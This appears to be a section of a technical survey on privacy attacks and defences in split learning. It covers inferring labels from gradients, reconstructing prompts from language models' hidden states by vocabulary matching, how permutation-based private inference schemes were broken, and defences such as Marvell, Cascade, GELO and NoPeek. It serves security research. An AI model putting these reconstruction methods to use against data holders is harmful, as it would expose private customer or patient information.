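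A passive server in split learning can test its attack on auxiliary records, for which it knows the answers, although success there may not carry over to the private records. When the private features are binary, the search described in the previous section also verifies its own results.

A low reported error can mislead a defender, because the attacker may have guessed someone's income, for example, from something it already knew that correlates with income rather than from the hidden values.

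### How the gradient reveals the label

In a U-shaped split, the server gets no labels, but the gradients it receives still depend on them.

Suppose the label holder keeps only the last layer, as company A does in SPNN. The server sends it a list of numbers *a* for one customer. The label holder calculates the score s = w·a + b, where *w* is the layer's weights, and turns it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The usual loss for a yes-or-no label *y* is

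L = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y. The derivative of the score with respect to *a* is *w*, so by the chain rule the gradient that goes back to the server is

∂L/∂a = (p − y)·w.

The factor p − y is negative for frauds and positive for honest customers, so the gradients of the two classes point in exactly opposite directions.

If w = (1, −2) and the network assigns a fraudulent customer and an honest one the same fraud probability, p = 0.1, the gradient is −0.9·(1, −2) = (−0.9, 1.8) for the fraud and 0.1·(1, −2) = (0.1, −0.2) for the honest customer. The server doesn't know w, but it can see that all the gradients in a batch lie on one line through the origin, in two groups on opposite sides of it. The smaller group is almost certainly the frauds. Their gradients also tend to be longer, here by a factor of nine, because the network gave them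 a low probability of fraud.

The label holder can't avoid this by averaging or shuffling the gradients, because the server needs the right gradient for each customer to train its own layers. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains this for a similar arrangement. SGLD does not help either. It adds noise to the weights, so *w* changes from round to round, but within a round every customer's gradient is still a multiple of the same *w*. Although SPNN never sends the server a label, the server can recover every training customer's label by sorting the gradients it receives.

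If the label holder keeps several layers, the gradient becomes (p − y)·∇h(a), where *h* is the function that those layers compute. The vector ∇h(a) differs from customer to customer, so the gradients no longer lie on a single line. Li and colleagues found that the gradients still reveal the labels. In their setting, the attacker is a data holder without labels, such as a media platform that shows a company's advertisements and wants to know which users bought the product. The company holds the labels, runs the upper layers and returns the gradients, which follow the same formula whoever receives them.

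Li and colleagues describe two attacks. The first uses only the length of the gradient. A network usually gives the correct label a lower probability for buyers than for non-buyers, because even interested people often don't buy, so buyers' gradients are longer. On Criteo, a large table of advertising data, this attack had an AUC above 0.9 at each point they examined in the first 500 training steps.

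The other attack compares the directions of the gradients. For any two records, the vectors ∇h(a) formed an acute angle, so two gradients point roughly the same way if the labels match and roughly opposite ways if they differ. In a batch of ten people with two buyers, a non-buyer's gradient points roughly the same way as seven of the other nine, while a buyer's points roughly the same way as only one. The attacker only needs to know which label is rarer. To make the test harder for defences, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the gradient of one known buyer, and the AUC on Criteo was 1, the highest possible value.

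In a test on pictures of skin lesions, Li and colleagues could still consistently infer the labels from gradients further down the network, at the attacker's own first layer. In SPNN, company B has no labels but receives the gradient of the first hidden layer, so it may likewise be able to find out which customers company A has recorded as frauds.

### Replaying the training

When there are many classes, gradients no longer divide neatly into two groups. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, have the attacker invent labels and a substitute for the label holder's layers, then adjust both until they produce the gradients that the attacker received. The attacker is again a data holder without labels. It minimises a loss with three parts:

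- the distance between the real gradients and the imitated ones
- the cross-entropy between the invented labels and the substitute's predictions, which favours definite labels that the substitute can predict
- a penalty if the invented labels do not occur in the expected proportions.

The attacker needs to know roughly how common each label is, which is often public for diseases or online purchases. Kariyappa and Qureshi recovered 99.68% of the labels on Criteo, where always guessing 0 would recover about 90%. With only the gradient term, the attack still recovered 97.75%. On CIFAR-100, the complete attack recovered 94.38% of the labels, but only 17.04% without the cross-entropy term.

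UnSplit, the attack that reconstructs pictures without auxiliary data, also infers labels by matching gradients. According to Kariyappa and Qureshi, it works well only if the label holder has a single layer. With two layers, it labeled 10.99% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Yet ExPLoit reached 99.84% on the same dataset with only the gradient term in its loss, which makes that loss almost identical to UnSplit's. ExPLoit tries 500 combinations of settings and keeps the one that matches best, while UnSplit ran with one fixed learning rate. UnSplit's failure may therefore be due more to tuning than to the depth of the label holder's network.

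Giving the label holder more layers offers some protection. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved several convolutional layers to the label holder's side, ExPLoit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.38% to 65.74%. They add that an attacker could try several designs for its substitute model and keep the one that fits best.

### Labels in the hidden values

A server can also infer labels from the hidden values it receives in the forward pass. As the network learns to separate the classes, the hidden values of customers with the same label move closer together. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested whether k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of groups by distance, could recover the labels. It worked well on simple pictures of clothing, where the network quickly learns to separate the classes, and improved in later training passes. The method needs no known labels and no gradients,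 so the noise that Li and colleagues add to gradients would not directly prevent it.

SDAR, the attack by Zhu and colleagues that imitates the data holder's first layers, infers labels in a U-shaped split by imitating the last layers as well. The server trains the imitation last layers on its labelled auxiliary pictures, then passes the private hidden values through its own layers and the imitation last layers to predict the labels. On CIFAR-10, SDAR predicted the correct label for about 98% of the private pictures at every split level from 4 to 7. PCAT, the earlier attack with auxiliary pictures, did no better than guessing at level 7.

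SDAR's stand-in tends to memorise the auxiliary pictures, so Zhu and colleagues replace some of their labels with random ones during training. Without this step, label accuracy dropped sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero, which is worse than guessing. The high accuracy depends on the same favourable auxiliary data as SDAR's reconstructions. The data holder kept only a pooling step and one dense layer, and the attack used the gradients only for ordinary training. A server that also extracted information from the gradients might need much less auxiliary data.

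Unlike the server, a data holder without labels owns a set of trained first layers, which gives it a further advantage. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that designed BlindFL) use these layers in an attack called model completion. The attacker adds new final layers to its own part of the network and trains the result on a few records whose labels it knows and many whose labels it doesn't. A company could, for instance, buy the known labels from its own employees. The attacker follows the protocol throughout. In these tests, two data holders each had half of the features. The scores are accuracies, except for the breast tissue images, which are scored by F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

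| Data | Known labels | Attack, training records | Attack, new records | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advertising) | 100 | 0.6828 | 0.6785 | 0.7132 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 0.6335 | 0.6370 | 0.7167 |
| Breast tissue images | 70 | 0.7614 | 0.7519 | 0.8340 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.8024 | 0.6299 | 0.8280 |

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the trained layers. With ten known labels on CIFAR-10, it inferred the correct label for 65.54% of the training pictures, compared with 11.57% when the same network's first layers were untrained. The attacker also needs enough useful features. On Criteo, it inferred almost nothing with 12.5% of the features but exceeded 65% accuracy with more than 35%.

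Model completion predicts labels from the attacker's features, so it will usually miss a fraudster who looks like an honest customer. Gradient attacks expose that fraudster most clearly, because gradients depend on the recorded label and the network's error is largest in such cases. But model completion also works for people who were never in the training data, and it gives the attacker a working model, which may be what the label holder was selling.

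Fu and colleagues also tested a simpler system in which the server has no layers of its own and only adds up the data holders' outputs. Each data holder then receives the gradient of the final scores, and the signs of this gradient were enough to identify every label in all six datasets they tried.

### What it costs to hide the labels

Adding noise to the gradients before returning them gives little protection if the noise is equal in every direction. In Li and colleagues' test on skin lesions, each gradient had 1,600 numbers. Suppose the noise has a total variance 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient. Its standard deviation along any single direction is only √(20/1600), or 0.11, of that length. The classes separate along one such direction, so the noise barely obscures the separation. In the test, even noise above this level left the direction attack with an AUC above 0.9.

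Li and colleagues therefore add noise where the classes differ. Their simpler method, max_norm, multiplies each gradient by a random factor so that its expected squared length matches that of the longest gradient in the batch. In the earlier example, the honest customer's gradient is a ninth as long as the fraud's, so the random factor is 1 + 8.94·ε, where ε is standard normal. About 46% of the time, this factor is negative and the honest customer's gradient points in the fraud's direction. The method needs no tuning, but it has no privacy guarantee and no setting for more or less privacy.

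Their main method, Marvell, chooses the noise that minimises a bound on what any attacker can learn from one gradient. If the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the classes' noisy gradients, a measure of how easily one can tell them apart, is at most ε, and ε is below 4, then no attacker's AUC can exceed

1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8.

The label holder limits the average variance of the noise to *s* times the squared distance between the two classes' average gradients. In the example above, that distance is √5, so with s = 4 the total variance can be at most 20. If all of the noise lies along the line between the classes and is equally strong for both, its standard deviation is twice the distance between them. The sum of the divergences is 5/20 = 0.25, and the bound is 0.72. If the noise is also normally distributed, the best attacker's exact AUC, rounded to two decimals, is 0.64. In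 the test on skin lesions, s = 4 brought both of Li and colleagues' attacks close to 0.5.

These figures apply to a single gradient, but training produces one for every customer in every pass. If the noise is fresh each time and the attacker can match up the directions from different passes, combining the gradients would raise the attacker's AUC in the same example from 0.64 after one pass to 0.96 after 25. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could exploit old gradients in this way.

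Marvell almost always preserved more of the network's accuracy than equal noise did for the same amount of leakage. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the data. Kariyappa and Qureshi limited the length of each gradient and then added equal noise, which reduced ExPLoit's label accuracy on pictures of clothing by 51.8 percentage points and the network's accuracy by only 2.26. The trade-off was also relatively good on Criteo, the only tabular dataset they tested, but on CIFAR-10 the defence reduced the attack's accuracy by 79 points and the network's by 38.

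Fu and colleagues tested four defenses that coarsen the gradients, including adding noise and compression. Some stopped the attack that reads gradient signs, but none was effective against model completion. Model completion relies on the attacker's first layers being good at predicting the label, which they must be for the joint model to work.

Another option is to change the labels themselves. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe label differential privacy, in which the label holder randomly replaces some labels before training. With *K* classes and a privacy parameter ε, each label stays correct with probability

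e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1).

If the label holder does this once and uses the altered labels throughout, an attacker can at best recover the altered labels, however many passes it observes. With two classes and ε = 1, each label has a 73% chance of being correct. This error rate is a serious problem when one label is rare. Among 10,000 customers with 10 frauds, about 2,687 honest customers would have a fraud label, along with only 7 of the real frauds.

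## Recovering text from the hidden states of language models

A server trying to recover text has two advantages that it usually lacks with photographs or customer tables. The first is that language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token comes from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each token in a customer's message is one of about 128,000 known possibilities, whereas a customer's income can be almost any number.

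The server also tends to know the data holder's layers. Few organisations can afford to train a language model from scratch, so most download an open one and either use it as it is or fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own texts). If the data holder runs the first layers of an open model unchanged, the server can download the same layers and run any input through them. The rotation theorem does not apply here, because it requires the starting weights to be secret.

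A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. Each later layer turns these lists into new ones, called hidden states, one for each token. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. Most current language models are "decoder-only", meaning that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) points out that the hidden state at the tenth token can therefore be regarded as an encoding of the first ten tokens. The server receives the hidden state of every token because its layers have to combine them.

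### Different prompts, different hidden states

Many steps inside a language model discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into practically the same three numbers. It was therefore reasonable to assume that different prompts could produce the same hidden state, in which case nobody could tell which prompt it came from.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state at the last token of a prompt *s* in a model with weights θ. With probability one over the random starting weights,

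s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The theorem applies to decoder-only models whose layers use only real-analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes most of those in current models. The starting weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. The model may then train for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with learning rates between 0 and 1.

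Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. For instance, x − y is zero only on a line, and a random point in the plane has no chance of landing on it. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. They construct one in which the last token copies information from the first position where the prompts differ. They then show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without volume.

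The theorem does not cover models with rounded weights or with functions that have a sharp corner, such as ReLU. It also does not rule out deliberate collisions, which someone could create by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof covers training by gradient descent, but developers usually train large language models with variants of Adam. Two hidden states could also differ so slightly that a computer would store them as the same numbers.

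Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in real models. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none that coincided. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states and added every possible next token to each. For one model this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions.

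### Testing one token at a time

A unique hidden state is of little use to a server that has to search through every possible prompt to find it. The left-to-right structure of the model makes the search much shorter. Imagine a toy model with three tokens, "no" = 1, "fever" = 2 and "cough" = 3, whose hidden state is the token's number plus a tenth of the previous hidden state. For the prompt "no fever", the server receives 1 and 2.1. It then proceeds as follows:

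1. It runs each token alone and gets 1, 2 and 3. Only "no" matches the first hidden state.
2. It runs "no" followed by each token and gets 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. Only "fever" matches the second hidden state.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran et al., 2025) calls this vocabulary matching. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a prompt of *N* tokens, it takes at most V·N trials, whereas searching all prompts of that length would take V^N. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a five-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials instead of about 3.4 × 10²⁵.

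In practice, the server needs far fewer trials. Thomas and colleagues have a language model rank the candidates by how likely they are to come next, which reduces the average to about 100 trials per token, or 500 for the five-token prompt. Recovering a 50-token prompt took them about two minutes. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so the server's results can differ slightly from the data holder's. The attack therefore accepts the first candidate whose hidden state is close enough to the one received, or the closest candidate if none is close enough.

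They tested the attack on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of prompts they recovered without error. The last two columns are for hidden states shuffled in a way explained below.

| Layer | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma, shuffled | Llama, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
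| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| 26 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

The few errors in the unshuffled case came mostly from odd formatting or accidentally repeated words, where the attack accepted a likely but wrong token before it reached the right one. Testing the whole vocabulary would avoid this but would take more computation.

SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, works on the same principle but orders the candidates differently. It adjusts an artificial embedding to bring its hidden state closer to the one the server received, and first tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the artificial one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the text does not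 have to be plausible for SIPIT to recover it. SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt it was tested on from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Both methods need the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. This limitation does not protect a data holder in split learning, who has to send the hidden state at every position.

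*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tests a slower variant on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. For each position, the method optimises an artificial embedding and looks for a matching token only at the end. On 100 ten-token prompts, it recovered 73% exactly with its standard settings and 96% with more optimisation steps and more candidates. These two versions took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token, while SIPIT took 0.65. SIPIT also recovered all of the same prompts, so the slower method's misses were due to its search and not to information missing from the hidden states.

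Their study also shows how an attacker can check the text it recovers. After choosing a token, the attacker can run it through the model and measure how far the result is from the hidden state it received. The total error over a prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the recovered text contained a mistake. An attacker who reconstructs a row of a customer table usually has no such test.

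Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that names, digits and technical terms are easier to recover than common words such as "the" and "and", but the error count is weak evidence for this. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 were of the type that begins a new word. Most tokens in English text are of that type, so the count does not show that they are recovered wrongly more often than others.

### Why shuffling did not help

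Cryptographic protocols can add and multiply secret values without revealing them, but they are slow at computing the non-linear steps of a language model. Three schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, avoid much of this slow computation by randomly shuffling the numbers in the hidden states and showing them to a party that runs part of the model, but Thomas and colleagues broke all three.

PermLLM sometimes shuffles the numbers within each hidden state and then shuffles the hidden states themselves. With *N* tokens and *d* numbers per hidden state, this allows

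N! · (d!)^N

different arrangements. Two tokens with three numbers each already give 2 · 6² = 72, and for a real prompt the count is astronomical. All three schemes cite such counts as evidence that nobody can undo the shuffling.

A server can identify tokens from shuffled hidden states without undoing the shuffle. It sorts the values in each hidden state it receives and compares them with the sorted values for each candidate token. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and its shuffled version (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7) when sorted. The positions of the tokens are shuffled too, but the first token's hidden state depends on no other token. The server can therefore run every candidate token alone, compare the results with all the hidden states it received, and remove the one that matches. It then looks for the second token among the remaining hidden states, and so on. Gupta and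 Raskar made a similar mistake when they counted the *N*! orderings of a dense layer without considering whether an attacker has to go through them.

STIP and Centaur make text harder to recover by giving the server shuffled model weights and withholding the embedding table. But in many language models the output layer uses the same table, so the server has it anyway. In other models, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it handles until it has built a vocabulary.

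STIP and Centaur also rely on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence between two sets of data. According to the theorem, an input has, on average, a lower distance correlation with a shuffled random linear transformation of itself than with a single random weighted sum of its numbers. Both papers conclude that a shuffled hidden state reveals less than a single number would, and consider that safe.

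The toy model above shows the flaw in this conclusion. Each of its hidden states is a single number, but the server can recover every token because it only has to choose among three possibilities. Thomas and colleagues argue that recovery from a single weighted sum may also be feasible with real hidden states, though they did not test it. They prove that distance correlation is a poor guide to recoverability in general, because one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still allow a more accurate reconstruction. The theorem also covers only a linear transformation of one embedding at a time, so it does not account for attention, which combines information from different tokens. Vocabulary matching works because attention makes each hidden state depend on the earlier tokens.

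Thomas and colleagues had no successful attack on unrestricted permutations, in which any number can move to any position of any token's hidden state. An attack may still be possible, because the shuffled numbers would include every value of the correct first hidden state, but the server could no longer compare one hidden state at a time. PermLLM uses these permutations at some steps, but its other steps expose enough to break it. Shuffling combined with a little random noise also resisted the attack in their tests, though they warn that a better attack might overcome it.

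### Deep layers and unknown weights

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that designed HFIA, search for the embeddings of all the tokens at once instead of testing tokens one by one. They adjust the embeddings until the model's hidden states match the ones received, then pick the token nearest to each embedding.

In deep layers, the gradients that guide this search become enormous, and the search fails. Dong and colleagues therefore write each embedding as a weighted sum of fixed basis vectors and search for the weights instead, keeping them within bounds. For Llama 3, their method has to find about 4,000 weights per token, while an older method that gives every token in the vocabulary its own weight has to find more than 120,000.

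The following results are for 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens each on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score measures how well the recovered tokens match the original ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Search method | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 75.3 | 27.4% |
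| 32 | Basis vectors | 56.0 | 4.0% |

This attack is less successful at deeper layers. But vocabulary matching loses almost no accuracy by layer 26 of a similar model, so the deeper hidden states must still contain the text, and depth only makes this attack's search harder.

The attack also works on long texts. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with an F1 of 86.88. Many of the wrong words were close to the original, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", so these errors would do little to protect the patient's privacy.

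They then tested attackers who do not know the weights but can feed their own texts to the model and observe the hidden states. One such attacker identifies the open model that the target was derived from and uses it as a substitute. Against a medical version of Llama 3, an attack using the original Llama 3 weights reached an F1 of only 32.1 on texts about mental health. Training the substitute to match the target's hidden states raised this to 43.4.

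Another attacker trains a network to translate hidden states back into text. On short prompts similar to its training data, the translator reached an F1 of 96.9, better than the attacks that use the weights. It was also less sensitive to changes in the model. A translator trained on hidden states from Llama 3.1 scored 78.6 on those from Llama 3. However, translators trained on general conversations did much worse on programming problems than on texts about mental health, so the attacker's training data has to be fairly similar to the private text.

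### Does fine-tuning protect the data holder?

Most of these attacks target a model that is no longer being trained. During split fine-tuning, the data holder keeps changing its own layers and does not tell the server how. Yao and Li conclude in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* that an honest-but-curious server usually cannot recover the text in this case.

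The test used a U-shaped split in which the data holder runs the embedding layer, the first transformer layer and the final layers. The server knows the original weights but has no auxiliary text. Its attack is a version of UnSplit that searches for embeddings instead of pictures and starts from the original weights instead of random ones. The texts were 1,024-token pieces of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of tokens the server recovered.

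| Model | Before the first update | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.57 | 0.415 |
| OPT | 43.55 | 2.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.08 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.82 | 0.12 |

Yao and Li's other tests show that the secret change in the data holder's weights does not explain the large drop after a single update, because the attack could still recover most of the text when the weights had changed. They repeated the attack after one update with dropout switched off. Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training, so even a server with the right weights would calculate slightly different hidden states. Without it, the attack recovered more than 80% of the tokens from GPT-2 and more than 50% from OPT. The attack also recovered more than 80% from GPT-2 when the texts were only 128 tokens long, but less than 1% when they were 256 tokens long.

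The change was also tiny. Yao and Li fine-tuned the full models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.000005. The first step of such a method moves each weight by about the learning rate, so the server's copy was still almost perfect after one update. But the attack adjusted that copy with a learning rate of 0.001, so a single step could move a weight 200 times as far as the data holder had moved it. In another test they reduced this rate to 0.0001, still 20 times the fine-tuning rate. The attack may have failed partly because it kept changing weights that were already nearly right.

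Yao and Li attribute the failure to dropout, layer normalisation, the size of the models and the length of the texts. Dropout hinders recovery by making the hidden states partly random, but it may not stop an attack that tests tokens one at a time. When Thomas and colleagues added so much noise to a model's embeddings that the model became almost useless, vocabulary matching still recovered most of the text in order. Neither they nor Nikolaou and colleagues tested dropout, so it is only an inference that such an attack would also work against it.

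*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of split. Its attack, BiSR, is also passive, but the server has more information to use.

| | Yao and Li | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the original weights | Yes | Yes |
| Has auxiliary text | No | Yes |
| Trains a decoder on auxiliary text | No | Yes |
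| Uses gradients as well as hidden states | No | Yes |

BiSR first runs auxiliary text through the original first layers and trains a decoder to turn the hidden states back into text. It then applies this decoder to the private hidden states and refines the result. The refinement also uses the gradients that the data holder sends back from its final layers. These gradients contain further information about the text because the labels are the text itself. Chen and colleagues report that BiSR recovered text better than earlier attacks on several language models, and still recovered private text with three types of defence in place. They attribute this to a "not-too-far" property, meaning that fine-tuning leaves the features an attack relies on largely unchanged.

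Yao and Li exclude trained decoders because, they argue, a server has no text similar to the private data, and if it did, the privacy would already be lost. The weak results of Dong and colleagues' translators on programming problems give the first claim some support, but a server that knows what the model is for can usually find similar text. The second claim is hard to accept, because a server that has a collection of ordinary medical conversations does not thereby know what a particular patient wrote.

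The assumptions about the attacker therefore explain more of the disagreement than the private, changing layers do. Those layers may matter more when the data holder has many of them and trains for a long time. For example, the original Llama 3 weights were a poor guide to the middle layer of the medical version. Even then, a decoder can tolerate differences that would make a search for an exact match go wrong.

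Li and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion about images. In *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) find that Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, leaks much more data during fine-tuning than conventional image networks do. One reason is that the server can use the original model as a ready-made stand-in for the data holder's layers. Another is that Stable Diffusion's design requires the data holder to send the outputs of several layers instead of one.

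Yao and Li also propose a simple defence, which is to carry out the first update on public text. This would add almost no work, since a batch in their tests has only 4,096 tokens. But the update changes each weight by about 0.000005, which is too little to hide much from a server that uses a better attack.

### Dividing the tokens or mixing them

Vocabulary matching needs an unbroken sequence of hidden states, starting from the first token. In *Hidden No More* (2025), a later version of their work, Thomas and colleagues propose a scheme called Cascade, which breaks up this sequence by dividing the tokens among several servers. Ritual, the company where they developed Cascade, explains that shuffling the complete table of hidden states cannot prevent the attack, but withholding part of the table can.

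In the toy example, a server that receives only the second hidden state, 2.1, has to test all nine two-token prompts instead of six short inputs. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a server that has the hidden states of tokens 1 and 5 but none in between has to guess four tokens at once, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁰ combinations.

A language model could shorten that search. If each missing token were among the model's top 100 predictions, only 100 million combinations would remain, few enough for a determined attacker to try. The gaps between a server's tokens therefore have to be long, especially in predictable text. A server that has several consecutive tokens from the beginning of the prompt can still recover them. The servers also have to exchange partial results, because attention combines all the tokens. Two servers that collude can fill each other's gaps. Thomas and colleagues report that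 Cascade is efficient and resists both their own attack and earlier ones, but it does not offer the guarantee of a cryptographic protocol.

GELO relies instead on secret linear mixing in trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. In its simplest form, the idea works as follows. Let H be the table of hidden states, with one row per token, and W the weights of a layer. The trusted hardware chooses a secret invertible matrix A and sends A·H to a faster processor outside. That processor multiplies it by W and returns the result, and the trusted hardware removes the mixing:

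A⁻¹ · (A·H·W) = H·W.

The outside processor does the computationally intensive multiplication but receives only mixtures of the hidden states. This works only for linear steps, so the trusted hardware has to do the nonlinear ones. The data holder also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

Simple mixing also leaves information that a server with the model's weights could use to identify the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the server receives their sum, (1, 1, 3), and the first plus twice the second, (1, 2, 4). Without knowing the mixing matrix A, the server can check whether the hidden state of a candidate first token is a weighted sum of these two rows. The correct state is, since 2·(1, 1, 3) − (1, 2, 4) = (1, 0, 2), but a wrong candidate such as (1, 0, 3) is not. The server could then move on to the second token, as in ordinary vocabulary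 matching. Rounding errors would make the test less exact.

The check works as long as the table has fewer rows than columns. A 50-token prompt gives 50 rows, while the hidden states of Llama 3 8B give 4,096 columns. If a batch had 4,096 independent rows, every candidate would pass, so a provider could block this test by mixing many prompts together or by adding enough random rows.

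## Trials of defences that leave hidden values visible

Most defences for split learning need less computation than Cascade or GELO. The data holder still sends one server readable numbers for every record, but first changes its layers or the numbers so that the numbers reveal less. The server can then train at close to normal speed. How well these defences appear to work depends largely on how strong an attacker the researchers tested them against.

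### Training against a simulated attacker

Li, Rakin and colleagues, in *ResSFL*, have the data holder attack itself during training. (This is not the group that studied label leakage.) A decoder *D* learns to turn the hidden values back into pictures, while the first layers *f* learn to make it fail. With *g* for the server's layers and SSIM for structural similarity, the objective is

min over f and g, max over D: ℓ(g(f(X)), Y) + λ·SSIM(D(f(X)), X).

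For each batch, the data holder first updates *D* to make its reconstructions closer to the originals. It then keeps *D* fixed while *f* and *g* learn to lower the whole sum. A larger λ favours privacy over accuracy.

A strong decoder needs about three and a half times as much computation as the data holder's layers. The first layers also resist attacks poorly in the early passes, when the server already receives hidden values. ResSFL therefore has a party with ample computing power first train resistant layers on a different set of pictures, with 8 channels at the cut instead of 128. The data holders start from these layers and adapt them slowly, using a small decoder that needs little computation.

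The attacker in this test had more information than most servers do. Several data holders trained in parallel and averaged their first layers, so the server knew the weights of *f*. It ran auxiliary pictures through the protected layers, trained four decoders of increasing size and used the best one. The results below are for CIFAR-100 with the cut after two layers. Higher errors mean better protection.

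| Defence | Accuracy | Error, smallest decoder | Error, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | – | 0.005 |
| Random (Laplace) noise on hidden values | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 8 channels, no simulated attacker | 63.4% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| NoPeek | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

Filling every picture with the average colour would give an error of about 0.07, so even the best decoder recovered little from ResSFL. The comparison may favour ResSFL, because its first layers had already been trained on a second collection of pictures. The two error columns also show how much the results depend on the attacker. If only the smallest decoder had been tested, NoPeek would have looked as good as ResSFL does against the best one.

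ResSFL's protection did not carry over to every dataset. Layers prepared on CIFAR-100 gave a reconstruction error of only 0.005 on CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits remained easy to recover (0.003). On faces the error was higher, at 0.021, but accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. All four decoders were ordinary convolutional networks, so it is unclear how well ResSFL would protect against an attacker with a generative model.

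### Penalising dependence on the input

NoPeek, which Vepakomma and other colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no simulated attacker. It adds a penalty for statistical dependence to the training loss:

(1 − α)·ℓ(g(f(X)), Y) + α·dCor(f(X), X).

The distance correlation, dCor, compares the distances between records' inputs with the distances between their hidden values. It is 0 if the inputs and hidden values are independent, and 1 if the hidden values are a rotated copy of the inputs. But a secret rotation can stop a server without outside knowledge from recovering the inputs, despite having the maximum distance correlation. Thomas and colleagues also proved that a lower distance correlation does not always mean less leakage.

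Zhu and colleagues tested NoPeek against SDAR, their attack that trains a stand-in for the data holder's layers. The attacker knew about the defence and trained its stand-in with the same penalty. On CIFAR-100, with 15 layers on the data holder's side, the results were:

| α | SDAR's error | Accuracy on training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.32% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.31% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.83% |
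| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.31% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.57% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that NoPeek is not a viable defence, because at α = 0.8 the pictures were still recognisable and accuracy had dropped sharply. The results at α = 0.4 support a milder conclusion, since the error had nearly doubled while accuracy had dropped by only two percentage points. However, the paper reports accuracy only on the training pictures, and the drop could be larger on new ones.

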